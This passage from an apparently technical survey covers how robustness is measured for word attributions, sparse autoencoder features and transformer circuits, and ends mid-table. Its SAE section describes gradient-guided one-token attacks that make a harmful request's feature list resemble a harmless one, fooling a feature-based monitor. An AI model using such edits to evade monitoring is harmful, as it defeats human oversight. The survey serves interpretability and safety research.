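The weighted footrule divides the difference in rank between a word and its replacement by their similarity, so a replacement that keeps the same rank scores zero however different the two words are. The unweighted version adds a fixed penalty when a word disappears from the list. Some of the fall from 0.59 to 0.03 may therefore be unrelated to whether the replacements are synonyms.

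### Stability compared with faithfulness

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, scored the same attribution methods on stability and on tests of faithfulness. To measure stability, they search for a version of the text that replaces up to a set number of words with synonyms and makes the ranking of the words as different as possible. The result is the lowest Spearman correlation they find:

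$$\min_{x'} \rho_S\big(E(x),E(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s(x)-s(x')|\le\tau$$

Here s is the model's score for its original answer, and τ limits how far that score may move.

They also define a measure called sensitivity, which has little in common with max-sensitivity. It is the smallest amount of noise that changes the model's answer when added only to the embeddings of the top-ranked words. A low value suggests that the method ranks words well, because noise in the words the model relies on should change its answer most easily.

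The researchers used 200 texts from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three separately trained copies of each classifier. The table gives some of their results for BERT, a language model from 2018. Each cell gives the results for film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles, in that order. The removal test measures how far the model's score falls when the top-ranked words are removed. Higher numbers are better in both columns.

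| Method | Removal test | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 / 0.511 / 0.461 | 0.458 / 0.002 / 0.115 |
| Gradient length | 0.371 / 0.273 / 0.251 | 0.850 / 0.798 / 0.843 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 / 0.285 / 0.256 | 0.853 / 0.832 / 0.869 |
| Random scores | 0.202 / 0.166 / 0.039 | −0.343 / −0.254 / −0.392 |

LIME ranked first of eight methods on the removal test in all three datasets, but last on stability in two of them. VaPGD ranked first on stability and sensitivity in all three. It scores words by taking several small steps through embedding space in the direction that lowers the model's confidence. The researchers designed VaPGD with their sensitivity measure in mind and calculate that measure with the same kind of stepwise search, so its first place on sensitivity is unsurprising. Its lead over the ordinary gradient on stability is small.

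The random explainer's stability is well below zero, even though unrelated rankings have an average correlation of about zero. This is because it produces a fresh ranking for each altered text, and the search keeps the one least like the original. The search can lower the stability of any method whose scores vary between runs in the same way. LIME relies on random sampling, so its value of 0.002 on Yelp reviews may partly reflect noise that the search picked out. An explainer that always ranks the words from left to right, the equivalent of the constant explainer, would get a perfect stability of 1.

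### Comparing models with one method

The flip rate comes from *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, which compared models instead of explanation methods. Researchers at the software company Workday scored words by leave-one-out, which requires access only to a model's outputs. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and altered each text in 18 ways, using six kinds of edit at three levels of severity. With six models, this produced 64,800 comparisons. Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, small models that read a whole text at once and attach a label to it. The other four are decoders, larger models that generate text.

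| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

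The decoders' average flip rate was 73 percent lower than the encoders'. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, because even the smallest decoder is more than 50 times as large as either encoder. They also warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading.

Most of the gap between encoders and decoders comes from edits that damage the text. When the researchers deleted words, the flip rate was 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders. When they replaced words with synonyms, or translated the text into German and back, the rate was at most 0.030 for encoders and about 0.02 for decoders. A study that allowed only meaning-preserving edits would have found both groups very stable and almost equal. The mix of edits and texts also affects the results for a single model. BERT's flip rate on film reviews was 0.413 in the main experiment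 but 0.589 in a smaller one that compared leave-one-out with LIME.

Deleting words makes some flips unavoidable. If a program deletes a fifth of the words at random, it deletes the top word about a fifth of the time, and no explainer could then rank that word first. The paper also doesn't specify how to match the remaining words with the originals. Its formula identifies the top word by position, so, read literally, it would count a flip when an earlier word is deleted, even if the same word still ranks first.

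Ties are another possible source of error. When several words share the highest score, the researchers choose one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. If a model is so confident that leaving out any single word has no measurable effect on its probability, all the words tie at zero, and the leftmost rule picks the first word of the text both before and after most edits. The explanation then looks perfectly stable but contains no information. The researchers raise the concern that very confident models might only appear stable, and respond by checking the cases in which the label stayed the same. That check would not remove these ties, and they do not report how many there were.

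### When the model's answer changes

An attribution explains a particular answer, so it can change greatly when the answer changes. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "negative" and "positive", and an edit lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.51 to 0.49 without changing each word's effect on that probability. Leave-one-out scores each word by its effect on the probability of the predicted label, which is now "positive". A word that raises the probability of "negative" by 0.2 lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.2, so every score changes sign and the ranking reverses. Kendall's tau between the two explanations is therefore −1, although the probability of each label has changed by only 0.02.

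The Workday results fit this expectation. Qwen 7B's label stayed the same in 96.1 percent of cases, and the top word changed in 12.5 percent of those. The overall flip rate was 14.7 percent, so the top word must have changed in roughly 70 percent of the cases where the label changed. Many of those flips were probably warranted, but the overall flip rate counts them all as instability.

Most measures avoid the problem by considering only altered texts that the model gives the same label as the original. This makes it harder to compare models fairly. If one model changes its answer under most heavy edits, a study will score its explanations mainly on light edits, but will score a steadier model's explanations on both light and heavy ones.

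The model's confidence can also change a lot while the label stays the same. In one attack by Ivankay and colleagues, the classifier's probability for "science and technology" rose from 0.78 to 0.95. The altered text met their condition, but it would fail the stricter one that Yin and colleagues use if τ were 0.1. A smaller τ allows less change in confidence but leaves fewer texts to test.

### Dividing by the model's own change

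The relative measures that Agarwal and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* keep the same-label condition but also take account of the model's own change. One of them, relative representation stability, divides by the change in the internal representation, h:

$$\mathrm{RRS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)}\right\|_p,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

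The maximum covers nearby inputs with the same label as x. The fractions divide each change by the original value, and the bars with the subscript p combine these relative changes into one length. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation is unstable. Relative input stability (RIS) has the same form but uses the input x in place of h. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the difference between the model's raw output scores rather than by a relative change.

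The choice of divisor can reverse a comparison. In the table, which uses invented figures, two edits change the input by the same amount, but the first has a much larger effect inside the model.

| | Change in explanation | Change in input | Change in representation | RIS | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 50% | 5% | 40% | 10 | 1.25 |
| Edit 2 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 4 | 20 |

The explanation is less stable under edit 1 according to RIS, but less stable under edit 2 according to RRS, because edit 2 changed the explanation a lot while hardly changing the model's internal representation of the input.

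Relative changes can be compared between methods with large and small scores, which the original Lipschitz ratio does not allow. But they give great weight to unimportant words. A rise in the score for "a" from 0.001 to 0.011 is a change of 1,000 percent, which outweighs a halving of the score for "tedious". A score of zero also leaves the fraction undefined. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on tables of credit, criminal-justice and census records, where these problems may matter less than in long texts full of words like "a" and "but".

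The paper altered 100 records from each of the three datasets in 50 ways each and compared seven methods, including random scores as a control. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation-based measure (RRS), by an average of 12.7 percent. The paper also proves that the input-based measure (RIS) cannot exceed RRS multiplied by a factor for how steeply the model's internal representation responds to its input. On the census data, this limit was on average 233 percent higher than the measured value, so one measure gives only a rough idea of the other.

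A model's steepness also affects stability scores that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most the model's largest gradient divided by twice the noise level σ. This upper limit doubles if the model is twice as steep. A study that compares these scores across models is therefore partly measuring how steep the models are.

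More noise lowers the limit, but it also changes what the scores describe. Although smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that being faithful to the model at x can still conflict with being faithful on average across a neighbourhood. A smoothed explanation can be faithful on average and still miss something the model does only at x.

The relative measures can reduce the penalty for a warranted change in the explanation, but none of them penalises an explanation for changing too little. The constant explainer therefore still scores a perfect zero, whatever the model does.

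### Which kind of failure counts

Like the model that Ju and colleagues built, rationalization models select some of the words in a text and label it from those alone, so a change in the explanation is always a change in the basis of the answer. Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to find short meaningless sequences, which they inserted into texts to try to change the selection without changing the label. They ran 200 tests, covering every combination of five models, five datasets, two encoders, two ways of training and two aims for the attack. The attack aimed either to stop the model from selecting its original words or to make it select only the inserted ones.

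The models were vulnerable to both kinds of attack and tended to select more meaningless words. Using BERT as the encoder, or training the model on words that people had marked as relevant, did not guarantee protection and made the selections easier to influence. Selection quality was measured only on inputs that kept their label, because a new label would change the selection more.

Zhang and colleagues treat these changes as a lack of explanation robustness. But the explanation is still faithful, because the new selection correctly shows that the model has started to rely on nonsense. Someone testing whether the explanation describes the model accurately should not count this against it, while someone deciding whether to use the whole system should, because the system's answers no longer rest on relevant evidence. Rationale-shift F1 gives the same low score for both purposes.

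In *SoK*, a review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) sort attacks partly by whether the attacker changes the explanation, the prediction, or both. They arrange the corresponding notions of robustness in a hierarchy and find that different authors use the same key phrase for different notions. Some of their formal results require that any point between two inputs is also a valid input, which is not true of text.

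Measures with a same-label condition test only for attacks that keep the prediction. If an attacker changes the prediction from "negative" to "positive" without changing the highlighted words, the unchanged explanation is a failure, because a person checking the highlights can't tell that anything happened. Noppel and Wressnegger note that notions of robustness can conflict when attackers have different aims. The constant explainer is an extreme case, since it passes every same-label test but its explanation also stays the same when an attacker changes the prediction.

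## How is robustness measured for features read from inside the model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains an activation by listing the features active in it, each with a short label. Most robustness measures for SAEs compare two such lists, one from the original text and one from the altered text. Li and colleagues set out a framework for this comparison in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, whose assumption about edit distance was discussed earlier.

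### From an activation to a list of labels

Producing the list takes four steps:

1. The language model reads the text, and researchers record its activation h at one layer, often at the last token. For the small model GPT-2, h is a list of 768 numbers.
2. The SAE gives each of its features a score by multiplying h by a table of learned weights W and adding a constant b.
3. A rule φ sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a threshold that it has learned for that feature. The features left above zero are the active ones.
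4. Researchers look up the labels of the active features. Another language model usually wrote these labels in advance, after reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$z = \phi(Wh + b)$$

For "a sometimes tedious film", the scores might be 3.1 for "boredom", 2.4 for "film review", 1.0 for "frequency" and −0.6 for "sport". A TopK SAE with k = 2 would return "boredom" and "film review". Li and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 to 131,000 features.

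Even the third step varies between studies. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) counts a feature as active if its value is above 0.1, while *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) counts it as active at any value above zero.

The list of labels is the explanation under test because people act on it. An auditor reads it to learn what the model is representing, and a monitoring system might raise an alarm when a feature labelled "harmful request" activates. Comparing lists shows whether features switch on and off consistently, but not whether the labels are right. Karne found that features labelled with a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in English, and nothing in the labels indicated this.

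Two lists of features are comparable only if they come from the same sparse autoencoder (SAE). Barez and colleagues report that when an SAE is retrained from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its features reappear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) changes the design of SAEs to make separate training runs agree better. Agreement between training runs is a different kind of stability from robustness to input changes, because the SAE changes while the text stays the same.

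### The untargeted and targeted objectives

Li and colleagues start from an ideal in which texts with similar meanings have similar feature lists and texts with different meanings have different ones. They turn each half of this ideal into a search. The untargeted search looks for the largest change in the features that a limited number of token edits can cause:

$$\max_{x'} \; d_z\big(z(x), z(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x,x') \le \epsilon$$

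Here $d_x$ is edit distance, ε is the edit budget and $d_z$ is the distance between two feature lists. This fits the general template, with the maximum as the aggregation rule. The targeted search picks an unrelated text u and tries to make the altered text's features resemble those of u:

$$\min_{x'} \; d_z\big(z(x'), z(u)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x,x') \le \epsilon$$

In one of the datasets, x is a harmful request and u is a harmless question. If the search succeeds, a monitor that uses only the features will receive a list close to the harmless question's.

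The targeted objective has no counterpart in the measures for attributions. It can detect an SAE that returns the same list of features for every text. Such an SAE would be perfectly robust to untargeted attacks, but its list for x would already match the list for the target text u before any edit. The framework does not include a rule for combining the targeted and untargeted results into one score.

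### Comparing two lists of features

To compare whole lists, which they call the population level, Li and colleagues use

$$d_z = 1 - \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k}$$

where $T_k(x)$ is the set of the k most active features for x. The fraction is the concept overlap ratio. They set k to the number of features active on the unrelated text u, even in untargeted attacks. With a JumpReLU SAE this number varies from text to text, so the same edit to x can receive a different score if x is paired with a different u.

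For a single feature, the distance is 1 if the feature is active on one text and inactive on the other, and 0 otherwise.

Other studies use other distances. Karne uses the Jaccard index, and *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which accounts for how strongly each feature is active. That paper also reverses the test by treating stable features as evidence that a paraphrase has kept the meaning, whereas Li and colleagues expect the features to be stable because the edit is small.

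Suppose two top-20 lists share 10 features. The overlap ratio is 10/20, or 0.50. The Jaccard index is 10/30, or 0.33, because the lists together contain 30 distinct features. Suppose also that two of the shared features have a strength of 10 in both texts and every other active feature has a strength of 1.

| Measure | Result | Result if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.33 | 1 |
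| Concept overlap ratio | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 1 |
| Strongest feature still active | yes | yes |

Half of the list has changed, but the cosine similarity is still high because the two strong features dominate it. The overlap ratio gives the strongest feature and the twentieth the same weight.

### What one changed token does

Li and colleagues adapted a search method originally developed by others to find prompts that make language models produce harmful text. The search uses the model's gradients to propose replacement tokens and keeps those that move the features furthest in the desired direction. Each attack could change or add only one token. For every combination of model, SAE and dataset, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs of texts whose feature lists overlapped by less than 30 percent before the attack, or less than 35 percent for the smallest model.

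In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20 to 30 percent. In targeted attacks, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. For example, changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its feature overlap with a headline about a runner from 27.1 to 61.3 percent.

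An overlap of 20 to 30 percent after an untargeted attack means that a text shares about as few features with its original as it would with an unrelated text. In an earlier version of the study, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), unrelated texts shared 31 to 33 percent of their features on average before any attack. Some of this overlap may come from the setup, since the researchers added the words "The previous sentence is about" to every text and read the activation at the end.

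Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60 percent of the selected features, and for about 90 percent when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation on the original text, probably because many of those features never activate. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which features a study selects. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues switched off 82 to 91 percent of features that were active on x but not on u. They switched off only 23 to 34 percent when they selected the most active features on x, some of which may be active on nearly every text.

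The researchers also tested unoptimised edits by asking a language model for 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym, and averaged the results. The overlap with the original was between 66 and 73 percent across five combinations of model and SAE, but none of the selected features switched on or off. SAEs are therefore fragile even under harmless rewording by the population-level measure, but not by the single-feature measure. Both results can be true if synonyms mostly displace weakly active features, which the single-feature test would miss because it covered only the most and least active ones.

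When Karne reworded whole English sentences, the Jaccard index averaged 0.63, which corresponds to an overlap ratio of about 0.77 for lists of equal length. This is hard to reconcile with the results above, because rewording a whole sentence seems to have preserved more of the features than swapping in a single synonym did. But the studies used different models and layers, and Karne's SAEs had only about 10 to 20 active features at a time, so the gap probably comes more from these differences than from the type of edit.

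### An average reported for a maximum

The untargeted objective is to find the largest change that any permitted edit can cause, but the reported score is an average over separate attacks. For a text of n tokens, Li and colleagues run n + 1 attacks, one to replace each token and one to add a token at the end.

Suppose the five attacks on a four-token text leave overlaps of 0.35, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25. The reported overlap would be 0.25, but under the definition it should be 0.10, because an attacker can choose the most damaging position. The published figures of 20 to 30 percent therefore make the SAEs look more robust than the formula would. The researchers also ran each search on a single graphics processor and expect more computing power to produce stronger attacks.

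The results also depend on how many tokens an attack may add or replace. The 2025 version tested adding up to three tokens and replacing one token separately. Adding tokens reduced the overlap with the original to 11 to 15 percent, while replacing one reduced it to 15 to 20 percent. The difference was larger in targeted attacks, where adding tokens raised the overlap with the unrelated text by 69 to 75 percent and replacing one raised it by about 30 percent. The current version reports that a one-token edit nearly doubled this overlap, but it used different texts and pairs chosen for their low initial overlap.

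### Did the model change too?

A trained SAE is deterministic, so its list of active features changes only when the activation changes, and some changes in the list may be warranted. Li and colleagues wanted to show that their attacks had disrupted the SAE's description of the model rather than the model itself.

As a control, the researchers used the probes mentioned earlier, which detect one broad property for each of the four datasets, such as whether a headline concerns business. They fitted the probes to the model's raw activations, before the SAE processes them, and all were at least 90 percent accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

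This is good evidence that the attacks did not erase the model's representation of the text. The evidence would be strongest if the feature and the probe were meant to detect the same thing. If a feature labelled "harmful request" switches off while a probe on the same activation still detects harm, the activation contained the information but the feature list did not show it.

The probe is much less informative about the rest of the list. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers and the business probe reads only the first. An edit that changes (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) to (1.9, −3.0, 4.0) hardly affects the probe, but any feature that depends on the other two numbers may switch on or off. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline about falling sales changes its meaning, so features for sales should disappear from the list even if a probe still classes the headline as business news.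 According to the paper's abstract, the attacks work without notably affecting the model's activations, but the probes support only the narrower claim that four broad properties remained detectable.

The 2025 version used a different control. The model completed the sentence "The previous sentence is about", and a second language model judged whether the content of this summary had changed notably. It had not changed notably in 93 to 100 percent of sampled attacks. But the model that Ju and colleagues built shows that the computation can change while the output stays the same, so this control also cannot rule out that the change in features was warranted.

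A more direct approach would be to divide the change in the list of features by the change in the activation, as Agarwal and colleagues do for attributions. If an attack changes 75 percent of the list, the ratio is about 1.9 if the activation moved by 40 percent and 37.5 if it moved by 2 percent. Only the second case would suggest that the SAE had greatly exaggerated a small change.

In the same paper, texts altered to attack one model also changed the feature lists of other models, though less strongly. Those models have their own SAEs with different features, so the attacks cannot depend entirely on a quirk of one SAE. SAEs may share a weakness, or the altered tokens may change the activations of different models in similar ways, in which case part of the change in the lists accurately reflects a change inside the models.

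What counts as warranted also depends on what the list is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues compare it with an ideal map from texts to their meanings, which suits someone who monitors requests for harmful content. Someone who wants to know what the model is computing needs the list to match the activation instead, including any odd effects of a meaningless token. One of Li and colleagues' examples looks like a failure by either standard. In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post, replacing the earlier word "several" with "Mesozoic" switched off a feature at "hurled", even though that feature responds to words such as "hurled" and "fled". This may not be a failure, because the feature's label only summarizes the texts that activate it most, and the feature may track something narrower.

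### Testing one feature at a time

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test how reliably a feature responds to texts of the kind that activate it, rather than searching for the worst edit. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new snippets that activate it, so a high value is good, unlike in max-sensitivity.

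Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some that were easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new snippets, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. To check whether faulty snippets explained these failures, the researchers showed annotators 62 snippets that had failed to activate their feature. The annotators rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of the snippets that did activate the feature.

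Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, apply the same idea to paraphrases:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1} \; P_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if feature i is active on x, and Para(x) is a distribution of paraphrases of x. The formula counts cases where a feature drops out but not cases where it wrongly appears. A feature active on every text would therefore score a perfect 1, which is the same problem as with the constant explainer. In the GPT-2 experiments, features active at least half the time scored between 0.96 and 1.00, but they would score at least moderately well even if unrelated texts replaced the paraphrases.

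Huang and colleagues traced the failures of rarer features to the cut-off in TopK SAEs. When k is 128, a feature ranked 128th is active, but a slight change in the scores can push it down to 129th and off the list. Under paraphrase, features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6 percent. This fits the synonym results of Li and colleagues, in which the lists changed but the strongest features stayed active. The comparison is limited because the Gemma SAEs in Li and colleagues' study use learned thresholds rather than a fixed k, while Huang and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs.

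Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the SAE reproduced the model's activations more accurately. The number of features in the SAE made little difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features and rose slightly when more features were active at once. The two studies used different models, different texts and mostly different types of SAE, and Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all of a text's tokens before applying the SAE. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

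### Training SAEs to be more robust

Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs with a penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text falls below its competitors on a paraphrase. On texts not used to design the penalty, the sensitivity of the rarer GPT-2 features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and the SAEs reproduced activations almost as accurately as before. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. These tests used ordinary paraphrases, so they do not show whether the SAEs would resist an adversarial search.

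The penalty could also keep features from changing when they should. Huang and colleagues note that some features may track wording or grammar, which a paraphrase is supposed to change. Training such a feature to stay active under paraphrase would raise its robustness score but make it less accurate.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, hid 30 percent of the tokens at random during training. Probes fitted to the sparse autoencoder's features then performed slightly better on unfamiliar data, but the study did not test adversarial edits.

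All these measures record whether a feature is active, but not whether the model uses it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests whether the model uses a feature by removing features one at a time while the model chooses between two names to complete a sentence. Removing a feature tied to a name lowered the model's preference for the correct name, measured in raw output scores, by an average of 0.89 in the original sentences and 0.79 in sentences with new places and objects. The model's overall preference also fell, from 3.73 to 3.47, so the features accounted for a similar share of it, about 24 and 23 percent. Features for "Jane" and "Tom" had slightly larger effects in the new sentences, while those for "Adam" and "Sid" had weaker ones.

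## How is robustness measured for circuits and other causal accounts?

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that certain components of the model carry out a behaviour and that the rest do not matter for it. Researchers sometimes compare the circuits they find on different inputs, as they do with lists of features. More often they keep one circuit fixed and test whether the claim holds on other inputs.

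### Testing a circuit by ablation

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 and performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". A typical test of the circuit has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
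2. They run it on a corrupted input with the same structure but three different names, so that no name is the right answer, and store the activations of all components.
3. They run it on the original sentence again, but replace the contribution of every component outside the circuit with the stored one. Only the circuit now carries information about John and Mary.
4. They compare the new logit difference with the first.

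A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if its output stays close to the full model's when the rest of the model is ablated. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest intact tests whether it is necessary. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### The recovery ratio

The usual score is the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{ablated})}$$

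Here m is the logit difference or another measure of performance. The three terms are the values of m for the model with only the circuit intact, the fully ablated model, and the full model. A ratio of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

In the following invented example, the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, and the circuit's logit difference differs from the full model's by 0.5 on every sentence.

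| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 11 |

The ratio exceeds 1 on sentence B because the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does. On sentence C the model hardly favors either name, so the denominator is close to zero and the same error of 0.5 produces a ratio of 11. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports ratios outside the range from 0 to 1. They make up 125 of the 817 it lists, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49.

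Averaging the effects before dividing reduces the problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides the circuit's average effect by the model's average effect, which would give 1.06 for the three sentences. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a ratio for each pair of inputs and averages the ratios, which would give 4.33. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours averaging first, partly because circuit-search methods also sum their scores over all inputs. It attributes very poor ratios on inputs with small denominators to the metric rather than to major defects in the circuit.

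But averaging first lets opposite errors cancel. On sentences A and B alone, this method gives exactly 1, although the circuit was wrong on both. The same paper defines an unfaithfulness score that averages |1 − ratio| over the inputs, which prevents errors from canceling. This score is 0.13 for A and B, but including sentence C raises it to 3.4.

Other studies change the ratio itself. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator of a similar ratio. This prevents division by zero but does little else, since a constant of 0.01 would lower the ratio for sentence C only from 11 to 9.2. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) marks the score as invalid if the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. Applied to single inputs, that rule would discard many of the cases in which the model gets the answer wrong,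 which a good explanation should also cover.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for the circuit behind a single prompt, so it can't average over many inputs to stabilize the denominator. It introduces Normalized Deviation Faithfulness, a metric that Barez and colleagues describe as keeping the score between 0 and 1. Wu and Barez report that circuits with 1.3 percent of the model's connections could recover, on average, about 60 percent of its performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A bounded score is easier to average and compare, but it has no separate values for circuits that overshoot the model or reverse its answer. CircuitKIT leaves its score unbounded by default, with an option to clip it to the range from 0 to 1.

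These choices also affect which circuit researchers select. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* selects the smallest circuit it finds with a ratio of at least 0.85, so a few inflated ratios could make a circuit that is too small look sufficient. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the circuit size needed to reach several targets, so readers can at least see how much the size depends on the cut-off.

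### How the ablation changes the score

The four steps above are only one way to run the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. It then varied the test for the IOI circuit. The circuit's discoverers, using a version of the ratio without the "ablated" terms, had reported that it recovers 87 percent of the logit difference.

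| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablating connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Replacing activations with those from one corrupted input instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ablating at every token instead of only where the circuit's description calls for it | Lower |
| Averaging over more corrupted inputs | Higher |
| Using sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
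| Dividing before averaging instead of after | Substantially higher |

The circuit's discoverers described it as a set of connections at particular tokens. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the closest match to the original claim, the median score was well over 100 percent. They suggest that such results would have made the discoverers much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

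Scores also varied between sentences when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Near-zero denominators could easily produce such outliers, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues for its own results. They are less likely to explain the spread among typical sentences, which suggests that the circuit matches the model on average but misses something on many individual inputs.

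Miller and colleagues also tested models that were compiled from a written program instead of trained, so their correct circuits are known. One of these models computes, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position. Positions are numbered the same way in every text, so replacing this connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. But replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information, which makes the connection look essential.

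An earlier study counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, and three automatic search methods failed to fully recover that circuit. All three methods replace activations with ones from other inputs, or approximate the effect of doing so. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match this kind of ablation and adjusted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the redefined circuit perfectly.

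They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Setting activations to zero is appropriate if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves that part in place and isolates the choice between the names. Neither method is a mistake, although zeros can push the model into internal states it never reaches on real text. This is a harder problem for a standard robustness formula than the near-zero denominator, because changing the ratio cannot settle which of the two tasks researchers should study.

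Some choices may change the score more than they change the mechanism that researchers identify. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used four ways of corrupting inputs to search for circuits in a protein language model, which reads sequences of amino acids instead of words. It then tested each circuit with the other kinds of corruption and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the underlying mechanism. This is only partly reassuring because all four methods replace activations with those from corrupted inputs, and the compiled model showed the largest disagreement between that approach and replacing activations with zeros. CircuitKIT evaluates circuits in several ways because changing the ablation can reverse how a single faithfulness metric ranks circuit-finding methods.

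### Inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most

An average score, however carefully computed, can hide rare failures. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits behaved least like the full model. They measured disagreement by the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities:

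$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde x)\big)=\sum_{t} M(x)_t \,\ln\frac{M(x)_t}{C(x,\tilde x)_t}$$

M(x) is the model's output, and C(x, x̃) is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the corrupted input x̃. The sum runs over every possible next token t. The divergence is 0 if the two outputs are identical. If only two names are possible and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 while the circuit gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 1.8.

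Besides the IOI circuit, they tested a "docstring" circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next parameter, and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year. For each circuit, they drew two samples of a million pairs of original and corrupted inputs, one matched and one unmatched. In the matched sample, the corrupted input resembled the original as closely as in the tests for which the circuit was developed, which for IOI meant that both inputs had the same place and object. In the unmatched sample, any corrupted input could be paired with any original.

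| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: largest | Unmatched: mean | Unmatched: largest |
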